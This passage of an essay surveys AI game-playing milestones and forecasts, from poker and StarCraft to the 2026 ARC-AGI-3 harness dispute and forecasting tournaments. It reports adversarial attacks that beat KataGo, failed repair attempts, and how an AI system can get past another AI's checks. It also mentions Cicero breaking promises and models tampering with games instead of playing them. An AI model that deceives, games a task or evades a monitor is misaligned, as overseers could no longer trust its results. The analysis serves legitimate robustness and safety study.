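| Match a novice at a random new game within ten minutes | Late 2028 | Not yet due | Open |
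| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | Early 2034 | AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games | Not by February 2023 |

Only the forecast for all Atari games was clearly too late, as the Go forecasts had been. In 2020 DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games in the usual test set. The median respondent had given the milestone a 10% chance of happening by 2021. Grace, in *atari early*, compared the result with the question's wording. The baseline came from professional testers for at least 49 of the games. Researchers had also picked 50 of the 57 at random from 123 eligible titles, so a method that can play them can probably play the rest. She concluded that the task was more likely than not feasible. A stricter reader could object that the question covered "all" Atari games, of which there are hundreds.

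Progress on Angry Birds, in which players use a catapult to knock down towers of blocks, appears to have been slower than forecast. Respondents who named years gave programs an even chance of beating the best humans within four years and a 90% chance within six, but no program had done so after more than six and a half. The miss is hard to prove under the survey's definition of "feasible", because no large company is known to have made a serious attempt and a well-funded laboratory might have succeeded. Grace noticed that the organizers of an annual Angry Birds contest had cited her survey as pressure to do better.

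The Go question asked when AI would beat the best players after training on only as many games as they had played, which AlphaGo had not done. The survey estimated that Lee had played perhaps 50,000 games in his life, and AlphaGo Zero needed roughly fifty times as many to overtake the version that beat him. The forecast also depended heavily on how the survey asked the question. Respondents who named years gave a median of 8.5 years for even odds, while the combined figure was 17.6, a difference larger than most of the errors in the table.

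The question about explaining moves is easier than it looks because the explanation only has to feel concise and complete to a layman. A chatbot can give such an explanation without giving the real reason for the move, which someone supervising the program would need to know.

### Scoring the forecasts

A Brier score measures how good a set of probabilities was. If $p_i$ is the forecast probability of event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, the score for $n$ events is

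$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The forecasts for February 2023 can be roughly scored using the answers of respondents who named years, interpolating linearly between their 10, 50 and 90% dates. These answers imply that about four of the eight game tasks should have been feasible by then. The score is 0.24 if only poker counts as achieved and 0.37 if Atari and the explanations count too (lower is better). The forecasts were therefore about as good as a coin toss or worse, and somewhat too optimistic in total. Eight related questions are too few for a firm verdict, but they give no sign that researchers generally expected game milestones too late. Across all 32 tasks the forecasts did better, with text and code arriving faster than expected and games and robotics more slowly.

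Brundage also scored his own forecasts for 2017. He was right about three ranges for Atari scores and about superhuman play in Labyrinth, a set of three-dimensional mazes. He was wrong about Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must do many things correctly before scoring any points. He had been 70% confident that a program would play it at a superhuman level by the end of the year. An OpenAI program passed the average human score in 2018. His Brier score on the five forecasts is 0.20, though the Atari ranges overlap and are not really separate successes.

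Forecast dates moved in both directions in later surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that a 2019 sample of 296 researchers expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 group had. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016, and 15 had moved later by the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Some of that shift is automatic, because a survey taken in 2022 can only give a later date for a task once expected in 2019.

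Forecasts for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier again between 2022 and 2023. An earlier version of the report, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), lists the six tasks that respondents in 2023 expected to be more than ten years away for AI, none of which is a game. Forecasts for AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people moved much further. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the date for even odds as 2061 in the first survey and 2042 in the December 2024 survey.

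### Poker: hidden cards and bluffing

A Go program can judge a position from the board alone. In poker, the value of a bet depends on what the opponent believes, and therefore on how the player would have bet with other cards. A player who bets only with strong hands is easy to read, so a good strategy has to mix its actions in the right proportions.

The leading poker programs learned these proportions by counting *regret*, which is how much more they would have won in practice hands by choosing a particular action instead of following their current strategy. One simple rule plays each action $a$ with a probability proportional to its total regret $R(a)$, ignoring negative values:

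$$\sigma(a)=\frac{\max(R(a),0)}{\sum_b\max(R(b),0)}$$

If the totals are $-20$ for folding, 30 for calling and 10 for raising, the program calls 75% of the time, raises 25% and never folds. With two players, the average strategy over many rounds approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A program playing its side of such an equilibrium can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

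In January 2017, Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals who specialized in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It won about 15 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands over 120,000 hands. The professionals looked for weaknesses during the day, and overnight the program computed better responses to bet sizes they had used that it had not analyzed closely.

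In 2019, Pluribus extended the two-player poker results to six players. With six players, following an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees against losses, because several opponents can together hurt the player who follows it. Pluribus still beat elite professionals over 10,000 hands, and its training cost only about $150 in cloud computing.

Whether this meets the survey's condition depends on what it takes to win the World Series. Pluribus started every hand with the same number of chips, whereas stacks grow and shrink during a tournament. In the discussion of *atari early*, a commenter added that real tables seat nine or ten and that, unlike professionals, the bots didn't try to exploit bad players. Luck matters so much in a single tournament that the commenter expected to win the World Series occasionally too. The condition is therefore easy to meet if "well enough to win" means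 having a chance, but impossible if it means winning reliably.

### Dota 2 and StarCraft II: real time and restricted rules

In Dota 2, two teams of five fight for about 45 minutes. Players see only part of the map, and a decision may not affect the outcome until much later. OpenAI Five, trained by self-play, beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019. The match allowed 17 of the game's more than 100 characters and left out some items. The program also read the state of the game from a data feed instead of the screen.

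OpenAI then let the public play against the program. It won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games, losing 42 games to 29 teams. This was a more demanding test than one match against champions, because thousands of people had a reason to look for weaknesses.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, had to deal with hidden armies and with strategies that each beat some others and lose to others. A program that trains only against its latest self can learn to beat one strategy, then the strategy that counters it, and eventually forget how to beat the first. To address this, DeepMind trained a league of programs, some of which trained only to find flaws in the main ones.

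In December 2018, AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each while seeing all visible parts of the map at once. One of them later won a game against a version that had to move a camera as a human does. By October 2019, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players while using a camera and with limits on how fast it could act.

AlphaStar met neither half of the survey's condition. Its top 0.2% ranking was well short of winning half its games against the very best players, and it received lists of units and their properties instead of "a video of the screen", as the question specified. DeepMind then moved on to other work, so it is unknown whether another year would have been enough. A careful scorer would still mark the forecast as missed in 2023, though a newspaper reader in 2019 might reasonably have thought that AI had beaten StarCraft three years early.

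### Diplomacy: negotiating in ordinary language

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory in Europe and negotiate in private before each turn, but their promises aren't binding. Self-play alone is a poor way to train a program for this game, because two copies of the program can develop conventions that no human would understand or trust.

Meta's program Cicero (2022) combined a planning module with a language model trained on human games. The planner predicted what everyone would do and chose Cicero's moves, and the language model wrote messages to fit the plan. In 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Negotiation turns lasted only five minutes, and the opponents did not know they were playing against a program.

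Cicero therefore played well but was not shown to be superhuman. Its behavior is more relevant to safety than its rank. Meta had tried to make it mostly honest, but Peter Park and colleagues later documented cases in which it broke promises. Those cases would matter just as much if Cicero had arrived when forecasters expected.

### Stratego: a large failure, then a cheap success

Stratego is a board war game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces. A piece's type stays hidden until the piece fights, and the player who captures the enemy flag wins. Stratego has more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible private hands in two-player hold'em, so poker methods that keep track of every possibility do not work for Stratego.

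DeepMind's DeepNash avoided the problem by not using search. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) trained it by self-play to approximate a Nash equilibrium. Their paper, *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, reported that it was the first AI to play Stratego at a human expert level. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives its rank as third on the online platform Gravon, so the best humans were still ahead.

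Ataraxos passed the best human Stratego players in 2025. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, played it against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, in a twenty-game match that it won with 15 wins, one loss and four draws. Niemeijer had three weeks to study the program, which did not adapt to him, and he earned $100 for each win. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

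The main difficulty in training was that strategies tended to go in circles, as they also do in StarCraft. In rock-paper-scissors, if a program plays rock too often, its copy learns to play paper, and the next version then learns to play scissors. Sokota and colleagues dampened these cycles with a penalty that limits how far the strategy can shift. They started with a strong penalty and large updates, then reduced both together as the program improved.

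During a game, Ataraxos chooses a move in four steps:

1. A *belief network*, trained on self-play games where the true pieces are known, proposes likely identities for the opponent's hidden pieces.
2. The program plays out each candidate move under many of these guesses.
3. A second network estimates the chance of winning from the positions it reaches.
4. The program adjusts its usual move probabilities in light of the estimates, as it would in one more step of training, and picks a move from the result.

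Training cost a few thousand dollars. Sokota and colleagues estimate that the earlier industrial effort took several years, dozens of researchers and millions of dollars. Christiano attributes the jump in Go to neglect followed by heavy spending. That explanation fits Stratego badly, because the large investment came first and fell short, and a small university team then succeeded with better methods. The survey had no question about Stratego, so nobody can say how surprising this was. But anyone who looks only at the projects with the largest budgets for early signs of new abilities could miss a case like this.

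The same techniques also produced the strongest programs for the cooperative card game Hanabi and the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*, and the first program to beat top humans at a shorter form of Stratego. All of these games have fast, accurate simulators, and Sokota and colleagues limit their claim about practical uses to problems where someone can build one.

Training now takes less computing power in other games too. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for an online war game with hidden armies in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. Those scores imply leads of about 180 and 100 Elo points, so "superhuman" here means clearly better than the best people, but by much less than AlphaGo Zero's lead of some 1,700 points over Lee.

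### NetHack

NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, remained difficult for AI for longer. The dungeon is different each time, death is permanent, and a full game can take tens of thousands of moves. Players also need to know a lot that the game never explains, such as which monsters are safe to eat.

In a 2021 competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, no program came close to finishing the game, and the best entries used handwritten rules instead of neural networks. Four years earlier, AlphaGo Zero had learned Go without human knowledge of it. The competition result is too old to show what 2026 systems can do, but it shows that success at board games didn't quickly carry over to every game with a simulator.

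### Weak players that beat KataGo

All these results measure strength against people who are trying to play well. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) instead tested KataGo, an open program far stronger than any human, against a second program trained only to beat it. KataGo's weights stayed fixed, so it could not learn from its losses. The attacker could use KataGo's network to predict its replies, and it trained with much less computing power than KataGo had needed.

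An early version of the attack got KataGo to end the game too soon under a scoring rule designed for computers. Go players objected that this was a technicality. The later attack won under ordinary play. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not defend the ring until it is too late to save it, and loses a large part of the board.

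The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Giving KataGo much more time to search reduced its losses but did not end them. The attack also worked against other strong Go programs without further training.

People can use this method too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned it from the attacker's games. In early 2023 he won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without computer help during play.

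By the Elo formula, a 97% score against KataGo puts the attacker about 600 points above it. Yet ordinary amateurs can beat the attacker, and KataGo easily beats ordinary amateurs. No set of ratings can fit all three results, because the attacker would have to rank above KataGo, KataGo above the amateurs, and the amateurs above the attacker. An Elo rating summarizes results against a particular group of opponents and is a poor guide to results against an opponent outside that group.

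Self-play helps to explain why the flaw survived millions of practice games. A copy of KataGo has the same flaw, so it would not rate building a ring as a good way to win. Neither side lost games that way, so training had little to correct.

### Attempts to repair the flaw

The obvious repair is to train KataGo on games against the attacker. Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness persisted in versions trained this way. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses more thoroughly:

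- training on positions that KataGo's developers had built by hand to show the problem
- repeated rounds in which a new attacker and an improved defender took turns learning
- replacing the convolutional network with a *vision transformer*, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly

Some of these defenses stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, winning roughly 80 to 90% of their games. Most of the new attackers still used some kind of ring. The failure of the third defense also makes it unlikely that convolution alone caused the vulnerability.

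Go should be an easy case for a defender because it is a closed game with unlimited practice. A company protecting a chatbot from harmful requests has neither advantage. The Go work shows that very high average skill doesn't guarantee the absence of such flaws, though it can't show how common they are in other systems.

### Why a hidden weakness is a different safety problem

When a capability arrives early, people have less time to prepare, and they can respond by starting sooner. A hidden weakness may lead people to trust a system more than they should, and extra time does not help much if they spend it on the wrong tests.

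Suppose a program fails in one kind of position that comes up once in 100,000 ordinary games. The chance that $N$ test games include it is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{N}$$

The chance of seeing a failure in 1,000 games is about 1%, so the testers will almost certainly report a perfect record. But an attacker who knows how to reach the position can make the program fail nearly every time. The tests correctly measured how often the program fails by accident, not how often an opponent can make it fail.

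KataGo fits Yudkowsky's description of AlphaGo after game four, "superhuman with bugs". A single system may both acquire a dangerous ability sooner than anyone expected and fail at a task that people have trusted it to do.

The second concern is especially serious when one AI system has to check another. A system that gains from getting past the checker is in the attacker's position, and the checker's good record on ordinary cases is little evidence of how it will perform against that system. The same kind of flaw could in principle help people stop a system that had escaped their control. But Wang and colleagues found KataGo's flaw by training against a frozen copy of it with free access to its network, and people facing an escaped system might have neither the copy nor the access.

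## General-purpose models in unfamiliar games, 2025 and 2026

KataGo, AlphaStar and Ataraxos each trained only on the game it played. Brundage had described this pattern in March 2016, writing that AI progress had been in general methods for building narrow systems, not in general systems. By 2025 researchers could take a large language model built for writing, coding and other work and test it in a game that was new to it.

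The clearest results come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The best model scored 0.50% at release, and by September the best score under roughly comparable conditions was 62.7%. The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with different software around it.

### The games and the scoring

In the games described in the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do, which object they control or how to win. The games are turn-based, so fast reactions don't help. They avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one that introduces the basic idea. Later levels combine what the player has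 learned.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 others, called the semi-private set, and keeps the last 55 for a competition. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so practice on the public ones should help only a little.

The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean everyone can. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two of them finished every level on a first attempt. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%.

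A level's score depends on how many actions the AI needed, $a$, compared with a human baseline, $h$. In the form given by *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a visual interface for such games, it is

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by first-time players who finished the level. If that is 10, an AI that takes 20 actions scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Thinking between moves doesn't lower the score. An unfinished level scores zero, and level six counts six times as much as level one. A cap on the game's total keeps very efficient play on early levels from making up for failure on later ones.

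The foundation changed this rule soon after release. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the original version compared the AI with the second-best of the ten human players and gave no credit above 100% for a level. If the second-best player needs 8 actions, the median player 12 and the AI 24, switching the comparison to the median player raises the AI's score from 11% to 25% without any change in its play. In the April revision, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.25% to 0.50% and overtook Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had led with 0.37%.

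### From 0.50% to 62.7%

The main results on the semi-private games, with the foundation's own test software, were as follows.

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March, rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| About June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The scores behind the first increase are not strictly comparable. According to posts collected in ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation had reworded its instructions to invite models to carry notes from one turn to the next. It did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000.

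Astra's score is about 125 times the score at release, but the scoring exaggerates the change in ability. A player has to finish each level to reach the next, and the later levels carry most of the weight. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, frontier models also follow a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, and once they understand a game they generally play about as efficiently as people. Suppose, then, that a model has the same chance $p$ of solving each of six levels and solves them at exactly human efficiency. Its expected score is

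$$E=\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{6} l\,p^{\,l}}{\sum_{l=1}^{6} l}$$

| Chance of solving each level | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 75% | 32% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 99% | 96% |

The first four rows happen to be close to the scores of Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Astra. On this crude model, the chance of solving a level rose from about one in ten to nine in ten in six months. This ninefold increase is very fast, but it explains only part of the 125-fold rise in scores. The rest comes from how the levels add up.

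### The dispute over the harness

A *harness* is the software around a model in a test that passes moves back and forth and determines what the model can remember. ARC Prize kept its own harness minimal because it wanted to measure the model, not the skill of whoever built the software. Its paper illustrates this concern with a harness from Duke University, which raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with or without that harness.

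In July, OpenAI objected that the official harness was minimal but not neutral. GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before it replies, and the harness deleted that reasoning after every action. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could still see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

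OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One retained the model's private reasoning, and the other, *compaction*, summarized old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The gain in score is sound because both runs used the same games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but that comparison is invalid because Opus 5 earned its score on the harder semi-private games.

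François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the complaint. He still ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark, but was willing to allow general settings available to any customer, provided testers report the settings and the cost.

In September ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves its private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does.

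| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% is mostly the effect of memory. It does not show progress over time, since the model is the same in every cell. The two figures also come from different effort settings. The gap is 36 points when both harnesses use maximum effort and 45 points when both use high effort.

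One odd result supports OpenAI's explanation. On the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little. A likely reason is that a model with private reasoning turned off does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which that harness keeps. ARC Prize has not tested this, as far as its analysis shows, but the result would be hard to explain if memory were unimportant.

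Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW explained that these scores come from different tests and acknowledged that its own launch coverage had made the same comparison. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports another objection, that the adapter is proprietary and rivals cannot access it. This objection is weaker because the adapter relies on features that OpenAI sells to its customers, ARC Prize has published its testing code, and Chollet's rule allows other companies to use their own equivalent features.

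The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models under identical conditions, but the adapter gives a better estimate of what a company's product can do, because the product comes with memory. Someone watching for dangerous abilities needs that estimate. According to OpenAI, the official test had understated GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games by almost two thirds.

It may have understated Opus 5 even more. Strands Agents, which makes open-source harness software, claims 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own harness. If that figure holds for games the model had never seen, nearly all of the ability that made news in September was available in July. But the figure comes from a vendor, and if it was measured on the public games, it means very little, since ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on those by replaying human moves.

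### Conclusions from the September result

In OpenAI's announcement of Astra, Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, called the model a "meaningful step change" in performance. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested at the launch that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model.

ARC Prize also described a step change in its own analysis, but said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average. Even its score on the Standard harness is above OpenAI's 48% estimate for the average human tester. ARC Prize's reservation is that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world.

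ARC Prize's results table has since listed scores of 97.46% for Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and 100.00% for GPT-6.2 on 17 November. The table has one figure per model and no column for the harness, so it does not establish that these scores are gains over 62.7%.

Most models were still far below those scores. Five others that ARC Prize listed in October and early November scored less than 6%. One of them, Inkling 2 Small, scored 96.5% and 81.7% on the two earlier ARC tests, which use static puzzles, but only 2.55% on the games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports an official score of 16.53 on the competition's hidden games, where programs have a nine-hour limit.

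A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 also did not make GPT-6.2 Astra the best model at everything. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that it scored 53 on a coding index, the same as its predecessor, and that users complained it repeated steps and stopped to ask strange questions during long tasks.

### How unfamiliar the games were

The low scores in March may have come as much from difficulty perceiving the games as from difficulty reasoning about them. A person sees shapes on a screen, but the models received each frame as a text grid of thousands of numbers or symbols. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five new games that imitate the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test, cleared every level of all five. The new games match the originals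 only approximately, because some of the original puzzles are spatial and become easier as text.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* likewise argues that perception matters more than planning in these games. ARC Prize disagrees, pointing out that Opus 4.6 could score 97.1% on one game with the right harness while reading the same kind of frames, so the format can't have been an absolute barrier. Both views could be right if a good harness mainly helps a model extract the important objects from the grid. In that case, models may already have been capable of much of the reasoning in March, and the scores rose steeply once perception and memory stopped limiting them.

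Practice on similar games is another possible explanation. Opus 5 was the first record-holder whose developer could have known the format well in advance, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles without seeing the hidden ones, although there is no direct evidence that it did. ARC Prize credited stronger reasoning instead.

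Results from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, give some support to the training explanation. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on the genre. One private benchmark can't prove that, and the result isn't evidence about Astra.

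ARC Prize had seen a similar problem with its older puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard color numbering in its reasoning, though its instructions never mentioned it. A hidden game can therefore be new to a model but belong to a familiar type.

Brundage's distinction no longer separates the two cases cleanly. A single trained model now plays dozens of games that nobody trained it on individually, whereas MuZero had to train on each Atari game separately. The same model also writes code and proves theorems. But the games are small puzzles with exact rules, and if developers did train on the genre, part of the result came from applying a general method to a narrow class of problems.

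### Whether anyone forecast the scores

ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI. It thought a model might solve a game but need far more exploration than a person. Astra's results contradicted that expectation within six months of the release. But ARC Prize never gave a probability or a date for it, and a rapid rise in scores does not by itself measure surprise.

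In July, when the best score was 7.8%, the newsletter writer Alberto remarked in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the benchmark would be saturated by the end of the year if the trend on the chart continued. He was half joking about people who extrapolate, but the adapter score reached the top in September.

Which line he had in mind matters greatly. OpenAI's models had gone from 0.43% to 7.8% in about three months. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% after three more years. An exponential curve, which multiplies the score by 18 every three months, gets there in less than three months. Astra's 62.7% was much closer to the exponential. Christiano calculated how many years ahead of the trend AlphaGo was, but nobody can do the same for Astra because the record is so short and there is no agreed earlier rate.

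In the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median forecast for an AI that matches a novice at a random new game within ten minutes was late 2028. ARC-AGI-3 is close to such a test, since half of the human attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes, but it contains only turn-based puzzles. Astra's result suggests that the forecast may prove too late, though it doesn't settle whether that is true for fast action games or long strategy games.

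### Pokémon and other commercial games

OpenAI cites several other games that GPT-5.6 Sol had played, mostly in public streams. The model finished Pokémon FireRed with a harness that gave it only images of the screen, and beat the card game Slay the Spire by operating a computer. It also completed the first stages of Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules. Strands Agents reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 also finished FireRed from screenshots but could not complete every ARC-AGI-3 game.

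The harness also affects how much the model has to do itself. If it receives only images, the model must find its own position and read the map, but some harnesses take this information from the game's memory or add tools for finding a route. A language model may also have read much of the extensive published advice about Pokémon, so finishing FireRed is stronger evidence of long-term planning than of learning an unfamiliar game.

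Slay the Spire 2 is a better test of how a model plays an unfamiliar game because it came out after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ended. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, showed the model beating one of the game's randomized daily challenges. But this was a single success in a sequel to a well-known game, and it came without a count of failed attempts or a comparison with human players. Models told to win a game have sometimes tampered with it instead of playing, so a claim like this also needs a record of the moves.

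### What later models took from AlphaGo

In March 2026, on the tenth anniversary of the match with Lee, DeepMind said AlphaGo's methods were still in use. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) connects the program to much of the company's later work, but some of his claims are much more specific than others.

| Later system | Connection that Hassabis describes | How specific it is |
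|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements | A language model combined with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search | Names the shared methods |
| AlphaEvolve, which looks for better algorithms | Explores computer code as AlphaGo explored moves | An analogy, with search in common |
| Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini | An approach "inspired by AlphaGo" | Names no method |
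| The latest Gemini models | Use "some of the techniques" from AlphaGo and AlphaZero | Does not say which |
| AI co-scientist, in which programs debate hypotheses | AlphaGo's "search and reasoning principles" | Mostly an analogy |
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | AlphaGo showed that AI could handle huge numbers of possibilities | Inspiration |

AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, is the strongest case. Formal mathematics resembles Go in a way that matters for training, because a computer can check a proof just as it can check who won a game. The claim about Gemini is much harder to assess, and DeepMind has an interest in presenting its most famous success as the source of its current products.

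The best-supported connection between reasoning models in general and game-playing systems such as AlphaGo Zero is reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked automatically. *ARC-AGI-3* says reasoning models can automate work in fields where the underlying model has enough knowledge and answers can be verified exactly. It also describes a training loop that could defeat a benchmark, in which a model invents puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning it produced. This resembles AlphaGo Zero's training, in which the program played against itself and the rules of Go determined the winner.

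That loop differs from AlphaGo Zero's training, however. The model has no opponent that improves along with it, so the developer must find another way to keep the puzzles suitably hard. AlphaGo Zero also learned by imitating its own search, which the puzzle loop doesn't need. And reasoning models start from an enormous amount of human writing, which makes them more like the original AlphaGo than like AlphaGo Zero.

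Reasoning models also came from work that has little to do with Go. ARC Prize traces OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, to chain-of-thought prompting, in which people got better answers from a language model by having it write out intermediate steps. Researchers first did this through prompts, and OpenAI later built the technique into the model.

Search reappeared when ARC Prize let Astra write and run code in a separate test. The model built its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it began with a pathfinding program, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked the predictions against what happened on the screen. Astra wrote down the rules it had inferred and searched with them, whereas DeepMind's engineers had written AlphaGo's search by hand and MuZero had learned to predict each game from a huge amount of play. Astra's approach works well when the rules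 are few and exact, as they are in ARC-AGI-3.

Hassabis told Fast Company Middle East that games are useful because they are a "microcosm of something important in real life" that researchers can practice many times. Mathematics and programming can also be practiced many times, which may be why reinforcement learning spread to them early. Yudkowsky was right in 2017 that some of AlphaGo's techniques were general enough to be useful elsewhere. The LessWrong commenter who objected to that argument in 2016 was also right that more was missing, since the models that now play unfamiliar games also depend on language modeling, which AlphaGo did not use.

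## Forecasting and safety rules after repeated surprises

Many forecasts about AI in general come with probabilities, unlike the Go forecasts from before 2016 and ARC Prize's expectations for its puzzle games. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has collected numerical forecasts from experts and superforecasters since 2022, and the dates for some of those forecasts have passed.

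### Four AI results from a 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that asked 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, with forecasts from 169 domain experts and superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the outcomes of the first 38 questions. Four of those outcomes are results on AI tests, and both the experts and the superforecasters had thought all four unlikely.

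| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

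AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad in July 2025. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 of seeing all of them. That is too low, because better language models help with all four tests. But however closely the results are linked, the chance of all four can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which the superforecasters put at 2.3%. The combination was therefore a large surprise to anyone who held their views.

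The experts did better than the superforecasters, assigning each of the four results two to four times as much probability. Multiplying the four ratios favors the experts by about 65 to 1, but this assumes the results are independent. If they are so closely related that they count as one piece of evidence, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1.

The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also predicted that machines would remove 32 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. So a general habit of underrating technology can't explain their errors about AI.

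On questions within the experts' own fields, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. As individuals, neither group beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but not enough to beat the trend rule. Hiroshi Yamashita's extrapolation for Go had also come closer than Rémi Coulom's expert judgment.

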